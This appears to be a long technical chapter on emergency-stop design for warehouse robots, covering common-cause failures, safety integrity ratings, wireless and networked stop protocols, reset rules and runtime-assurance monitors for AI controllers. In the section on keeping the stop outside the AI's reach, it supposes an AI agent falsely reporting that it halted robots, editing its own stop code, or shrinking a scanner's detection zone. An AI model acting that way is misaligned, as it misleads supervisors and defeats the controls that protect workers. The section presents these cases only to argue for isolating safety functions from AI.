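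Testing more often can reduce missed stops as much as adding a second channel. A single channel tested monthly misses 365 stops per million, fewer than a pair tested yearly with β at 10%. With β at 5%, a pair misses 242 stops per million if tested yearly, 18 if tested monthly, and about 1,670 if tested only once every five years.

### How large the shared part is

Designers usually estimate β with a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, reproduce one that Humphreys proposed in 1987, which scores eight factors such as separation, similarity, procedures and training. The resulting β ranges from 0.1% with the best score on every factor to 30% with the worst. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies the same method to digital control systems in nuclear plants. The checklist in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions,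 has 37 questions and gives values of 0.5% to 5% for controllers and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that perform the stop. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the standard does not explain its scores.

Field data suggest that these estimates are often too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They proposed values of β between 11% and 20% for valves, detectors and other equipment, whereas the industry's 2013 handbook had used 5% to 7%. The rates varied widely between installations, and some installations had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment. The study did not cover controllers. The exact values do not transfer to a warehouse robot, which has different parts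 and works in a milder environment, but a designer still has reason to repeat the calculation with β at 10% or 20% before relying on a result at 5%. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, have since updated the handbook's values.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several channels to it. For example, if a technician sets a scanner's range wrongly, the wrong setting is the root cause. Having the same technician set every scanner on the robot is a coupling factor, because the mistake can then affect them all. Using the same hardware, software, location, procedures or interface for several channels also couples them.

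Using different components in each channel weakens this coupling. A button's mechanical contacts are unlikely to wear out in the same way as a radio receiver's electronics. But Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it adds complexity and gives maintenance staff more ways to make mistakes.

### Why machine stops have a rating per hour

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most reliable. For a function needed no more than once a year, the level depends on its probability of failure on demand, which is 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for SIL 2 and 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for SIL 3. Most machine safety functions act much more often, so their level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

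When a stop is used often, its dangerous failures are counted per hour, because the probability of failure on demand can greatly overstate the number of dangerous events. If a worker opens a robot cell's gate every hour, and the switch that should stop the robot has the single channel's probability of failure, 4.4 × 10⁻³, multiplying this by 8,760 openings a year gives 38 dangerous events. That figure is wrong because the first event would reveal the fault. The switch fails dangerously only 0.009 times a year, and almost every failure leads to one dangerous event, so there are about 0.009 dangerous events a year. Lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology give the same reason for the hourly measure: when demands are frequent, the next one will probably arrive before anybody can make the equipment safe.

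Two standards apply this measure to machinery. IEC 62061 adapts IEC 61508 and uses SIL 1 to SIL 3, while ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) compares the scales. The last column converts each rate into years.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | 1 to 11 years |
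| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The designer sets the required performance level (PL) based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. In Lundteigen's example, a circular saw must stop when a worker opens its door. An injury would be serious and workers open the door often, but they have room to get away, so the stop needs PL d.

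The hourly rate is λ for a single channel and ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ for 1oo2. If λ is 10⁻⁶, a single channel just misses PL d. A pair with a β of 5% has a rate of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the range for PL e. If β is 10%, the rate rises to 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ and the pair drops to PL d.

The calculated rate is not enough, because both standards also limit how a designer may build the function. ISO 13849 defines five categories of structure. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without automatic checks, and category 2 adds checks. Categories 3 and 4 must keep working after any single fault, and category 4 must also detect faults before they accumulate. In Lundteigen's table, only category 4 reaches PL e.

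A rating also covers the whole function, so the failure rates of the sensor, the controller and the output device are added together, and the least reliable of them largely determines the result. For the saw, Lundteigen calculates failure rates of 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the single door switch and 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ for a pair of contactors. Leaving out the controller, the total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, or SIL 2. A third contactor would barely change this total, so the designer would do better to improve the switch.

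The hourly measure doesn't always suit an emergency stop. Lundteigen says engineers often treat the stop as frequently needed, although some sites need it less than once a year. Neither IEC 62061 nor the IEC guidelines (2024) cover such rare use. For a stop used this rarely, the probability of failure on demand describes the risk better.

### Checks, tests and repairs

Automatic checks reduce λ by finding faults before anyone needs the stop. Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of dangerous failures that these checks detect. If a contactor has two dangerous failures per million hours and the checks detect 75% of them, λ falls to 0.5 per million hours. The checks help only if the machine stops when they detect a fault, or if a technician repairs the fault before anyone needs the stop.

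Even frequent use of a redundant stop may not reveal that one channel has failed. When a worker presses a button with one failed contact, the other contact stops the robot and nobody notices anything wrong. To find the fault, the safety controller has to compare the two channels, or a technician has to test each one separately.

A proof test, a technician's periodic test of the complete function, can miss faults. For example, pressing the button while the robot stands still might not reveal a brake that grips too weakly to stop the robot at full speed. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) includes failures from such undetected faults in its formulas. Suppose a yearly test of a single channel misses a type of fault that causes 10% of the channel's failures. Over ten years without a replacement, the average probability of failure on demand rises from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 8.3 × 10⁻³.

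The 61508 Association also covers staggered tests, in which technicians test the channels at different times. If they test one channel in January and the other in July, they have a chance to find a common-cause failure every six months. This roughly halves the pair's probability of failure on demand without extra tests, if a technician who finds one dead channel checks the other at once.

Repairs can undo much of the benefit of redundancy if the machine keeps running. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of channels that are tested yearly, each with a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and assume no common-cause failures. Hidden faults disable the pair for 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. If the operator disconnects both channels during a month-long repair and keeps the machine running, the pair is unavailable for a further 1.5 × 10⁻³ of the time, more than 50 times as much. Stopping the machine during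 the repair avoids this.

An AI planner can also change the failure rate of parts by making them operate more or less often. In Lundteigen's saw example, the contactor has a mean time to dangerous failure of about 55,000 years if it switches once a day, but only 57 years if it switches once a minute for 16 hours a day. If an agent sends robots so close to people that the robots' scanners stop them every minute, and each stop switches a contactor, the agent wears out a part that the emergency stop may need.

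### Two apps that share a cloud account

Suppose two supervisors each have a phone with a stop button for the warehouse robots. Both apps use the same cloud account, server and warehouse Wi-Fi. Assume, for illustration, that each phone fails to send a command once in 1,000 attempts, for example because its battery is flat, and that the shared services fail once in 100.

One phone misses about 1.1% of stops and two phones together miss 1.0%, so the second phone adds almost nothing. A designer who assumed that the phones' misses were independent would multiply 1.1% by itself and expect 0.012%, which underestimates the missed stops by a factor of about 80.

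The shared services cause about 91% of each phone's failures, far above the 30% maximum of Humphreys's checklist. Estimating β for the two phones from a checklist would therefore understate how often they fail together. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend modeling anything whose loss disables the whole function, such as a power supply, as a separate block and adding its probability of failure to the total. The cloud account belongs in such a block.

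Hauge and colleagues describe a fire at an oil and gas facility during which several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. The valves all drew hydraulic power from one unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Each valve might have passed any test on its own, so the analysis had to include the unit that powered them.

A software update can disable both stop buttons even when the phones share no hardware. If the vendor updates both apps on the same night and the new version can't log in, neither button will work. Updating one phone first and testing its stop button before updating the other limits this risk.

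Copies of an AI model have a similar weakness. Three cameras in a 2oo3 vote on whether a person is in the way are not fully independent if they all feed the same model. If that model fails to recognize someone crouching under a grey blanket, all three will probably vote that the aisle is clear. A laser scanner would be a more independent second channel because it measures distance and does not need to recognize a person.

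### Listing what the stops share

Designers can find these dependencies by tracing each stop from the person's hand to the motor. This adapts the steps that Rausand and Lundteigen give for analysing common-cause failures:

1. List everything each stop needs, including power, networks, accounts, software versions, locations and the people who maintain it.
2. Put the lists side by side and mark each item that more than one stop needs.
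3. For each marked item, determine whether its loss would stop the robot or leave it running without a working stop.
4. Separate the items whose loss is dangerous, replace one with a different type, or make their loss stop the robot.
5. Disable each remaining shared item in a controlled test and try every stop.

The bin-fetching robot has a stop button on its side, a radio handset and a stop command in a cloud console. The button and the handset's receiver are wired to the safety controller. The cloud command travels over the internet and Wi-Fi to the robot's main computer, which sends the same safety controller a request to cut the torque.

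| What the stop needs | Button | Handset | Cloud | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller and torque cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | The robot may keep moving whichever stop someone uses |
| Robot's battery | Yes | Yes | Yes | The motor loses power and the spring brake closes |
| The same technician and test procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | One oversight can leave a fault in all three |
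| Software update from the robot's maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | A bad update to the safety controller can disable all three |
| Radio reception in the aisle | No | Yes | Yes | The robot stops when it loses the handset's signal, but a cloud command does not arrive |
| Robot's main computer | No | No | Yes | The cloud command has no effect |
| Internet link, cloud account and server | No | No | Yes | The cloud command does not arrive |

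The battery needs no further work because losing it stops the robot. Losing the handset's signal is also safe because, as Lundteigen notes, European machinery law requires a wireless machine to stop automatically when it doesn't receive the correct signal. The safety controller and the torque cut-off need the most attention.

Suppose a button, a handset and a cloud stop all act through the same safety controller and cut-off. The parts unique to each fail on 0.1%, 1% and 5% of demands respectively, and the shared parts fail on 0.05%. If the unique parts fail independently, all three fail together on one demand in two million. Including the shared parts raises missed stops to one in 2,000, and a fourth button connected to the same controller would not noticeably change that. A second way to cut the motor's current, with its own controller, would reduce missed stops to about one in 39,000 if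 5% of controller and cut-off failures affected both routes (a β of 5%).

The AI agent may also send its transport jobs through the server that carries the cloud stop. A flood of faulty jobs could then both cause an emergency and delay the stop command. The designer should therefore add the agent's dependencies to the list and compare them with those of each stop.

The calculation also assumes that somebody can use all three stops. At night, when the building is empty, nobody can reach the button or the handset, and a remote supervisor has only the cloud stop, which fails about once in 20 attempts. A technician who enters the aisle at night should carry the handset.

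## Stopping a machine from a distance

Someone at the other end of the aisle cannot reach the red button on the side of a robot. They may be able to stop the robot with a wireless button, by calling a control room on the site, or by sending a command over the internet, which can go to one robot or a whole fleet. Whether each of these stops can count as a safety function depends largely on what happens when its connection fails.

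| Remote stop | How the signal travels | If the connection fails | Can it be a safety function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified wireless button near the machine | By radio to a receiver wired to the safety controller | The machine stops | Yes |
| Button in the site's control room | By wire or over the site's network | The machine stops, provided that the link is a safety circuit or uses a safety protocol | Yes, on the same condition |
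| Command over the internet | Through an app, an account, a server and the robot's main computer | The machine usually keeps going | Usually not |

IEC 62745 requires every safety-related stop on a wireless control to reach at least SIL 1 or PL c and to keep working after any single fault (IEC, 2017). Some products exceed this minimum. FORT Robotics (2026) lists SIL 3 and a range of up to 200 metres for its wearable Wireless E-Stop Pro. IEC 60204-1 does not allow a wireless emergency stop to be the only one on a machine, and a draft second edition of IEC 62745 repeats this rule (IEC, 2025). Voting on the draft closed in February 2026 and publication is planned for June 2027, so its details may change.

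A stop icon on a control-room screen does not normally qualify as a safety function, because the command passes through the software that runs production. An operator with a certified button may still press it too late when watching the machine through a camera. If the picture arrives half a second late and the operator takes one second to react, a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 3 metres before the operator presses the button. Stopping a machine from a control room is better suited to dangers that develop over minutes, such as a fire.

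### Why silence must mean stop

If a robot stops only when it receives the message "stop", it will not stop when a worker presses the button on a handset with a flat battery or when a steel rack blocks the radio. The robot receives nothing, just as it does when nobody has pressed the button.

In a safe design, the handset continually sends short "heartbeat" messages that mean the button is not pressed. A watchdog in the robot's safety controller stops the robot if the next valid message does not arrive in time. The wired emergency stop works on the same principle, so a broken wire has the same effect as a pressed button.

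Under IEC 62745, a passive stop happens when the machine loses the wireless handset's signal, for example through loss of range, battery failure or interference. The time limit depends on the machine's risk assessment but should not exceed 0.5 seconds. The standard also requires a quick way to stop the handset from transmitting, such as a battery that comes out without a tool. If the button on such a handset jams, the worker can stop the machine by pulling out the battery.

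Some handsets send an explicit stop message before they go silent, so the safety controller can stop the machine without waiting for the watchdog to time out. If the message does not arrive, the timeout still stops the machine.

### A safety protocol over an untrusted network

A control-room stop button may share network switches and Wi-Fi with cameras and office computers, none of which was designed for safety. The standard IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2021) treats such a network as an untrusted "black channel" and puts the safety checks in the devices at both ends. Those devices must detect when the network loses, delays, damages or repeats a message.

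OPC UA Safety, an open protocol from the OPC Foundation, uses these checks. If the robot's safety controller needs to know the state of a button in the control room, the exchange works like this:

1. The safety controller restarts its watchdog and sends a request that contains its own ID and a new sequence number.
2. The button's controller copies both into its reply. It adds the state of the button, its own ID and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the contents of the message.
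3. The safety controller recalculates the checksum and compares the sequence number and IDs with those it expects.
4. If everything matches and nobody has pressed the button, the robot may keep moving, and the safety controller begins again at step 1.
5. If no valid reply arrives before the watchdog expires, the safety controller stops the robot.

| What goes wrong | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Interference changes part of a message | The checksum does not match |
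| A message arrives late or never | The watchdog expires |
| Network equipment repeats an old message | The sequence number is out of date |
| A reply comes from another machine's button | The sender's ID is wrong |

Without the sequence number, a faulty network switch could store the reply "not pressed" and keep sending it after the operator pressed the button. Each copy would have a correct checksum and the right sender, so the robot would keep moving.

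One faulty message does not have to stop the robot immediately. In OPC UA Safety, the receiver can discard it and wait for another while the watchdog keeps running, but a second error within a set interval triggers the safe reaction immediately. In FSoE, a safety protocol for EtherCAT industrial networks, several checksum errors in a row make the watchdog time out and put the device in a safe state, according to Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety*. A faulty message does not give the robot more time to move in either protocol. IEC 61784-3-19, a protocol that the IEC (2024) has since published, adds redundancy and cross-checking to the same basic checks.

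A damaged message can occasionally have a matching checksum by chance. IEC 62745 uses the formula Λ = R × ν × b to limit how often this may happen. R is the probability that an error in a message goes undetected, ν is the number of safety messages per hour, and b is the number of receivers. Λ must be less than 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the stop. A handset that sends a message every 50 milliseconds sends 72,000 an hour. If it has one receiver and its stop only just meets PL c, at 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, R must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹³, or one message in 2.4 trillion.

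A frozen safety controller cannot check its own watchdog timer, so OPC UA Safety requires safety-related monitoring of how often the receiver's program runs.

The safety protocol protects only the message. The amended IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2024) warns that adding a safety protocol to a standard device does not turn it into a safety device. If a tablet's touchscreen freezes while someone is pressing stop, the protocol can still accurately deliver the message "not pressed". The standard also leaves protection against intruders to other standards.

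### Stopping distance and false stops

Take a handset that sends a message every 50 milliseconds to a robot moving at 2 metres per second. The watchdog expires after four losses in a row, 200 milliseconds after the last good message, and cutting the power takes another 50 milliseconds. If the radio fails just after a good message, and the worker presses the button at that moment, the robot travels this far before braking starts:

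2 × (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.5 metres

If the brakes then slow the robot at 5 m/s², it needs another 0.4 metres to stop, for a total of 0.9 metres. When the radio works, the next message carries the stop command, and the robot travels at most 0.2 metres before braking.

Delayed messages can be worse than lost ones. The OPC Foundation gives the worst-case delivery time as twice the watchdog time, because two exchanges in a row can each take just under the limit. With a 200-millisecond watchdog, a press of the stop button in the control room could take almost 400 milliseconds to reach the robot, which would travel 0.9 metres before it started braking.

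The stop signal has to last long enough for a message to carry it. A quick tap on a screen might end too soon unless the software holds the signal. IEC 62745 prevents this on handsets by requiring a safety stop button to latch whenever it sends a stop.

Radios lose some messages in normal use, and four losses in a row stop the robot even if nobody is in danger. The handset sends 576,000 messages in an eight-hour shift. If each message has the same independent probability p of failing to arrive, the expected number of false stops is:

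576,000 × (1 − p) × p⁴

The factor (1 − p) is the probability that the message before a run of losses arrives, and including it means that a long run counts only once. At 1% loss, the formula gives 0.006 false stops per shift, or about one every 175 shifts. At 5% loss, it gives 3.4 per shift, which is 600 times as many.

Losses often come in bursts, for example when a forklift briefly blocks the signal. Suppose the handset still loses 1% of its messages on average, but after each loss the next message has a 50% chance of failing too. The 5,760 lost messages then form 2,880 runs with an average length of two. One run in eight lasts at least four messages, which causes 360 false stops per shift, or one every 80 seconds.

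The table shows the effect of changing the number of losses that the watchdog allows.

| Losses in a row that cause a stop | Distance before braking | False stops per shift, 1% independent loss | 5% independent loss | 1% loss in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 m | 0.57 | 68 | 720 |
| 4 | 0.5 m | 0.006 | 3.4 | 360 |
| 6 | 0.7 m | Almost none | 0.009 | 90 |
| 10 | 1.1 m | Almost none | Almost none | 5.6 |

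The length of the gaps matters more than the average loss rate. One percent of an eight-hour shift is 288 seconds. If that time consists of gaps of a tenth of a second, the robot never stops falsely. With gaps of one second it stops 288 times, and with one long gap it stops once. A designer therefore has to measure the gaps in the actual building, preferably with the racks full and the forklifts running.

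Sending messages more often does not prevent these false stops, because no messages get through during a signal gap longer than 200 milliseconds. A second radio on another frequency can fill some gaps, but a steel rack may block both radios. The designer can also allow ten lost messages and halve the robot's speed to 1 metre per second. This causes far fewer false stops, and the robot travels 0.55 metres before braking, almost the same as before.

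### Out of range, and paired with the wrong machine

A robot that relies on a handset must stop when it leaves the handset's range. It may stop in a blind spot where no radio command can reach it, and someone then has to walk to it. Stopping is safe on a level warehouse floor, but a vehicle in traffic may need a different response.

Some handsets are also designed to stop transmitting automatically after a period without commands. Under IEC 62745, such a handset must first send neutral messages for a period that the manufacturer states. These messages keep the connection alive without commanding any dangerous movement. The machine must stop when that period ends. If several handsets with emergency stops are communicating with one machine, switching off any of them must also stop it, because someone could otherwise be relying on an emergency stop button that no longer works.

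The robot must not start moving simply because the signal returns. If a worker is holding a drive lever forward when the connection drops, the lever may still be forward when the connection comes back, and the robot could lurch ahead. IEC 62745 therefore requires the receiver to wait for a neutral message before it accepts any command for a dangerous movement, so the worker has to release the lever and push it again.

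Every message a handset sends contains an address code, and a receiver responds only to messages with the right code. A worker who takes the wrong handset from the charger may therefore stop a robot two aisles away while the nearest one keeps moving. According to the standard, factory-set codes are more robust than codes that users can change, because users cannot defeat them, even by accident.

A worker cannot tell from the address code which robot the handset controls. IEC 62745 requires the handset to show that it is transmitting, but showing that the machine is receiving is optional. The handset's lamp could therefore be lit even if no nearby robot responds to it. A worker can easily check by pressing the stop at the start of a shift and watching which robot halts.

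On a handset, a yellow background marks an emergency stop, which must work at all times. A "general safe stop" can be black or red but must not have a yellow background, and it needs to work only while the handset has control of the machine. If the control room has control, pressing the handset's general safe stop may do nothing.

### Stop commands over the internet

A stop command sent over the internet typically lacks the features that make a wireless button dependable. The app sends the command only when somebody asks for a stop, so a broken connection can go unnoticed until then. The command also has no guaranteed delivery time, and the failure rates of the phone, the server and the robot's main computer have seldom been assessed for a safety function. FORT Robotics' wearable button sends its stop command over Bluetooth, while the company's cloud application manages and configures devices.

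An engineer could in principle run a safety protocol over the internet, since the black-channel approach is designed for untrusted networks. But every delay longer than the time limit would stop the robot. The network may also have to meet conditions that the operator cannot check. In its amendment to IEC 61784-3, the IEC (2024) says that a product's safety manual should state any such conditions, for example the maximum number of routers and switches, and where appropriate explain how to verify them. A warehouse operator can count the switches in its own building but does not control the routers between the building and a data centre.

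An internet command is still useful as an ordinary process stop, especially when an agent is giving bad orders to a whole fleet. If a supervisor sends a stop to 100 robots and each independently has a 1% chance of missing it, the chance that all 100 stop is only 37%. The server should list every robot that has not confirmed a standstill. Resending the command to those robots raises the chance to 99%, but resending does not help if the server has failed.

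The fleet can also use a slow heartbeat. For example, the server could renew each robot's permission to move every ten seconds, and a robot that received no renewal for a minute would park. When the supervisor halted the fleet, the server would stop sending renewals, so even robots that missed the command would park. A robot moving at 2 metres per second could travel 120 metres in that minute, so the heartbeat would not protect someone standing in the aisle. An internet outage of more than a minute would also halt the warehouse.

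A remote signal can also press the emergency stop button on the machine. IDEC's XW1E button contains a solenoid, an electromagnet that drives the button into its latched position when it receives current, according to Automation World's *Assisted Emergency Stop* (2026). Somebody must then reset the button by hand. Because the solenoid needs current, the button stays unpressed if a wire breaks or the network fails. A designer would have to add a watchdog to stop the machine when the signal is lost. People beside the machine can still press the button themselves.

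### Reset only after someone has looked

Suppose a supervisor in the control room stops a stacking robot after a carton falls. A worker enters from the far side to pick up the carton and is hidden behind a pallet, so the cell looks empty on camera. If the supervisor could reset the stop and restart the robot from the control room, the arm could hit the worker.

For wireless stops, IEC 62745 requires a deliberate reset on every handset used to stop the machine. Restoring power must not cancel the stop, and a reset must be impossible while the system detects a fault. These rules prevent an accidental reset, but the person holding the handset may still not see the whole danger area. The standard therefore suggests adding fixed reset buttons where a person can see that the area is clear.

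ISO 13850 is stricter. A clause quoted by D'Ascoli and colleagues requires one or more fixed reset devices on or around the machinery unless the person can observe the emergency stop's whole span of control. Where those devices are required, releasing the handset's button is not enough, and somebody has to go to the machine and confirm that the reason for the stop has gone.

For the stacking robot, the fixed reset button belongs outside the cell, where nobody inside can reach it and the person pressing it can see behind the pallets. If no single position gives a full view, the cell needs more than one reset button, and a person must press each one after checking the area visible from it. As after any emergency stop, the robot then waits for a separate start command.

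After a fleet stop, releasing all 100 robots with a single click would bypass these checks. Inspecting the robots one at a time, at two minutes each, would take three hours and twenty minutes. The warehouse can save time by dividing the floor into zones and releasing the robots zone by zone. Each zone needs enough reset buttons that every part of it is visible from at least one of them.

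## Keeping the stop outside the AI's reach

The supervisor who halted the whole fleet from a console could have typed "stop" to the AI agent instead. Like any ordinary process stop, that command would do nothing if the software had frozen, and even working software could delay it. If the program handles one message at a time and is waiting four seconds for the model's reply, it won't process "stop" until the reply arrives. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 6 metres in those four seconds.

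The model may also misread the command. If the supervisor types "stop the robots by the loading door", the model has to work out which robots those are from positions that may be several seconds old. It may halt the wrong robots, or report that it has halted the right ones when it has sent no command.

Finally, the software may have changed. A routine update can introduce a bug into the code that handles the stop, an intruder can delete that code, and an agent with permission to edit its own program can alter it.

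### A safety controller that the AI can read but not change

A separate safety controller avoids all of these failures because it reads the buttons and scanners directly and can remove the torque regardless of what the agent does.

The agent should still be able to read the safety controller's status. If the agent can see that someone pressed the button on robot 12, it can keep other robots out of the aisle instead of sending one to finish the job. The safety controller can send out its status, such as "button pressed" or "scanner field occupied", and ignore anything that comes back over the same connection.

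The only message the safety controller can safely accept from the agent is a request to stop. A false stop request interrupts production for a few minutes, whereas a false reset could injure someone, so the agent may add a stop but never remove one. The agent also should not be able to change the safety settings. By shrinking the scanner's detection zone to ten centimetres, for example, it could make the stop useless without disabling it. Only a technician at the machine should be able to change the zone.

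Designers can separate the safety program from the AI to different degrees. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, can run the AI in one and the safety program in another. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a robot computer that offers this arrangement in *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics*. The computer also has a "safety island", an isolated part of the chip with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs. An external safety relay shares even less with the AI, so fewer things can cause both to fail.

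Updates over the internet can undo this separation. According to 42how, the central computer of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus supports Wi-Fi and LTE, a mobile network standard. It is unconfirmed whether Optimus also has a local stop that nobody can change over the internet. Such a stop would need either wiring that runs straight to the motor drives or a program in memory that only a technician at the robot can rewrite, so a button that only sends a stop signal to the central computer would not qualify.

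### The Simplex design

A safety controller that can only cut the torque halts the robot for every problem, even when slowing down would be enough. The Simplex design, a form of runtime assurance, lets a simple controller correct a complex one and then hand control back. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It works like this:

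1. The complex controller, which may contain an AI model, proposes a command. Nobody has proved that its commands are safe.
2. A simple monitor predicts where the machine could be by the next check if it followed the command.
3. If a backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller takes over. It does something simple that engineers have checked in advance, such as braking.
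5. Once the machine is well within its limits again, the complex controller can resume.

The condition for switching to the backup uses two sets of states, where a state is, for example, a robot's position and speed. The safe region contains every state within the machine's limits. *Certified Control* (2021) defines the recovery region as the smaller set of states from which the backup can always keep the machine in the safe region. The monitor switches to the backup at the boundary of the recovery region, while the machine is still within its limits.

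Suppose the bin-fetching robot's route crosses a painted line into a packing area where the speed limit is 0.3 metres per second. The robot approaches at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the backup brakes at 1.5 m/s². If v is the robot's speed, u the limit, a the deceleration and t the time between checks, the monitor may let the robot continue at full speed only if its distance from the line is at least:

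vt + (v² − u²)/2a = 0.15 + 0.72 = 0.87 metres

If the AI planner has lost track of the line, it keeps proposing 1.5 metres per second. One metre from the line, the monitor accepts the command because the robot will be 0.85 metres away at the next check. At 0.85 metres, it rejects the same command because the robot would be only 0.70 metres away at the next check, too close to slow down in time. The backup then brakes the robot, which reaches 0.3 metres per second with 0.13 metres left before the line. If the monitor had acted only after the robot crossed the line too fast, the robot would have travelled at least 0.72 metres into the packing area while still above the speed limit.

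The guarantee holds only if the robot brakes as well as the designer assumed. If spilled water halves the deceleration to 0.75 m/s², the backup needs 1.44 metres to slow the robot to the limit, and the robot crosses the line at about 1 metre per second, more than three times that limit. The designer could assume a wet floor everywhere, but the monitor would then intervene up to 1.59 metres before the line even when the floor is dry.

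Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this drawback for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system has several backup controllers and calculates the recovery region during operation to suit current conditions. They report that it stayed safe when they injected faults, and that it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

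The rule for when to switch to the backup is the hardest part to design, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). The paper describes a system for autonomous vehicles that calculates every position the vehicle could reach in the near future. The backup takes over if any of those positions overlaps with an obstacle or with a position another vehicle could reach. A rule that suits one machine may not suit another, so engineers have to design it for each use.

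Some machines also lack a backup simple enough to prove safe in advance. An aircraft, for instance, can't just brake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains the general idea. The system accepts a new command only if it has found a safe path from the state the command leads to, so it can always return to the last safe path it calculated. Mehmood and colleagues prove their design safe and apply it to groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that occasionally issue unsafe commands.

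### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

Engineers can build a simple monitor and backup under existing safety standards. Using AI inside a safety function is harder under those standards, and some forbid it. ISO and IEC address this problem in a technical report, TR 5469, which India has adopted verbatim as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report is informative and sets no requirements.

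TR 5469 suggests sorting each use of AI by its role in safety. The warehouse examples below illustrate the levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A camera model that stops the robot when it recognizes a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model that warns of a worn contactor |
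| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, but does not run in it | A tool that checks the safety controller's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner whose routes change how often the scanner has to stop the robot |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model that forecasts stock levels on an isolated computer |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

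Separation makes the designer's job much easier. At level D, the existing standards apply whatever the AI's class, and the AI may keep learning while in use. At levels A to C, the AI must stop learning before it goes into service, and TR 5469 gives no adequate approach for Class III technology.

The bin-fetching robot's planner may not qualify for level D even if it can't access the safety controller. In TR 5469, one example of level C is AI that increases or decreases how often a safety system has to act. A planner does this whenever it chooses between an empty aisle and a busy one. The designer should therefore rate the scanner's stop for the busiest routes the planner could choose.

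TR 5469 describes the switch to a simple backup, as in Simplex, and a "safety cage", which limits the AI's commands to a permitted range. For example, it could reduce a command for 1.5 metres per second to 0.3. If the range is too narrow, the machine just follows the cage's limits and gains nothing from the AI. A fixed range is also usually unsuitable for machines with inertia, because they do not respond instantly. A robot that receives the lower limit only at the painted line, for example, is already going too fast.

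ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, also titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 covers requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Part 1 became a registered project in May 2024, and the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. In June 2026, NVIDIA, which helps lead the work, still described the specification as upcoming.

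Some manufacturers already advertise compliance. In its *POSITRON Whitepaper*, on humanoid robots, Synapticon claims that its design complies with both TR 5469 and TS 22440. The paper describes a predictable safety loop kept strictly separate from the AI, which follows the approach in TR 5469. But TR 5469 sets no requirements and TS 22440 is unfinished, so a buyer should ask which tests the product has passed.

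### When the safety function itself uses AI

A laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for both. An AI model that interprets camera images can tell the two apart, and cameras on the walls can show someone behind a rack, where the robot's scanner can't detect them. This could prevent both needless stops and collisions.

NVIDIA (2026) announced such a system, Halos for Robotics, in June 2026. The robot maker Agility is building parts of it into the system that detects people around its humanoid robot Digit. Another part of Halos uses cameras mounted around the workplace:

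1. An AI model tracks people and vehicles in the images and reports events, such as a worker entering a loading area.
2. A monitor watches for conditions in which the model may be unreliable, such as dim lighting, a blocked camera or a lost connection.
3. Another program combines the reports from several cameras and discards those that are too uncertain or too late.
4. A decision program on the safety island uses the remaining reports to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off its own safety sensors.

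NVIDIA's main example is an automated forklift that loads trailers. Its sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which makes the forklift move very slowly or stop. When the cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, the decision program mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. The program switches that system back on when a worker enters the area or the monitor raises an alarm.

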